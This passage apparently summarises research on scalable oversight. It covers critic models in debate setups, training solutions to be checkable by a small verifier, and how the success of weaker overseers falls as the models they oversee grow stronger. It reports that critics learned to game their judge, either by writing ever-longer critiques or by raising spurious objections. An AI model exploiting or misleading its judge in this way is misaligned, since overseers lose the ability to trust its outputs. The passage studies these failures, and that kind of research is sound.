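Training a critic also creates a second model that can learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. The word limit prevented it, but also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a study from the same year by Wells and colleagues, which used a similar design with smaller models. Accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

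Some researchers instead train models to write solutions that a small verifier can follow. Elasky and colleagues point out that such training rewards answers for being easy to check, which is not quite the same as being true. They also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who measured how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger model in four games, one of them debate. At a given difference in ability, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games they succeeded less often as the model they oversaw got stronger. A judge with a critic may therefore be able to supervise a model somewhat stronger than itself but not one far stronger.
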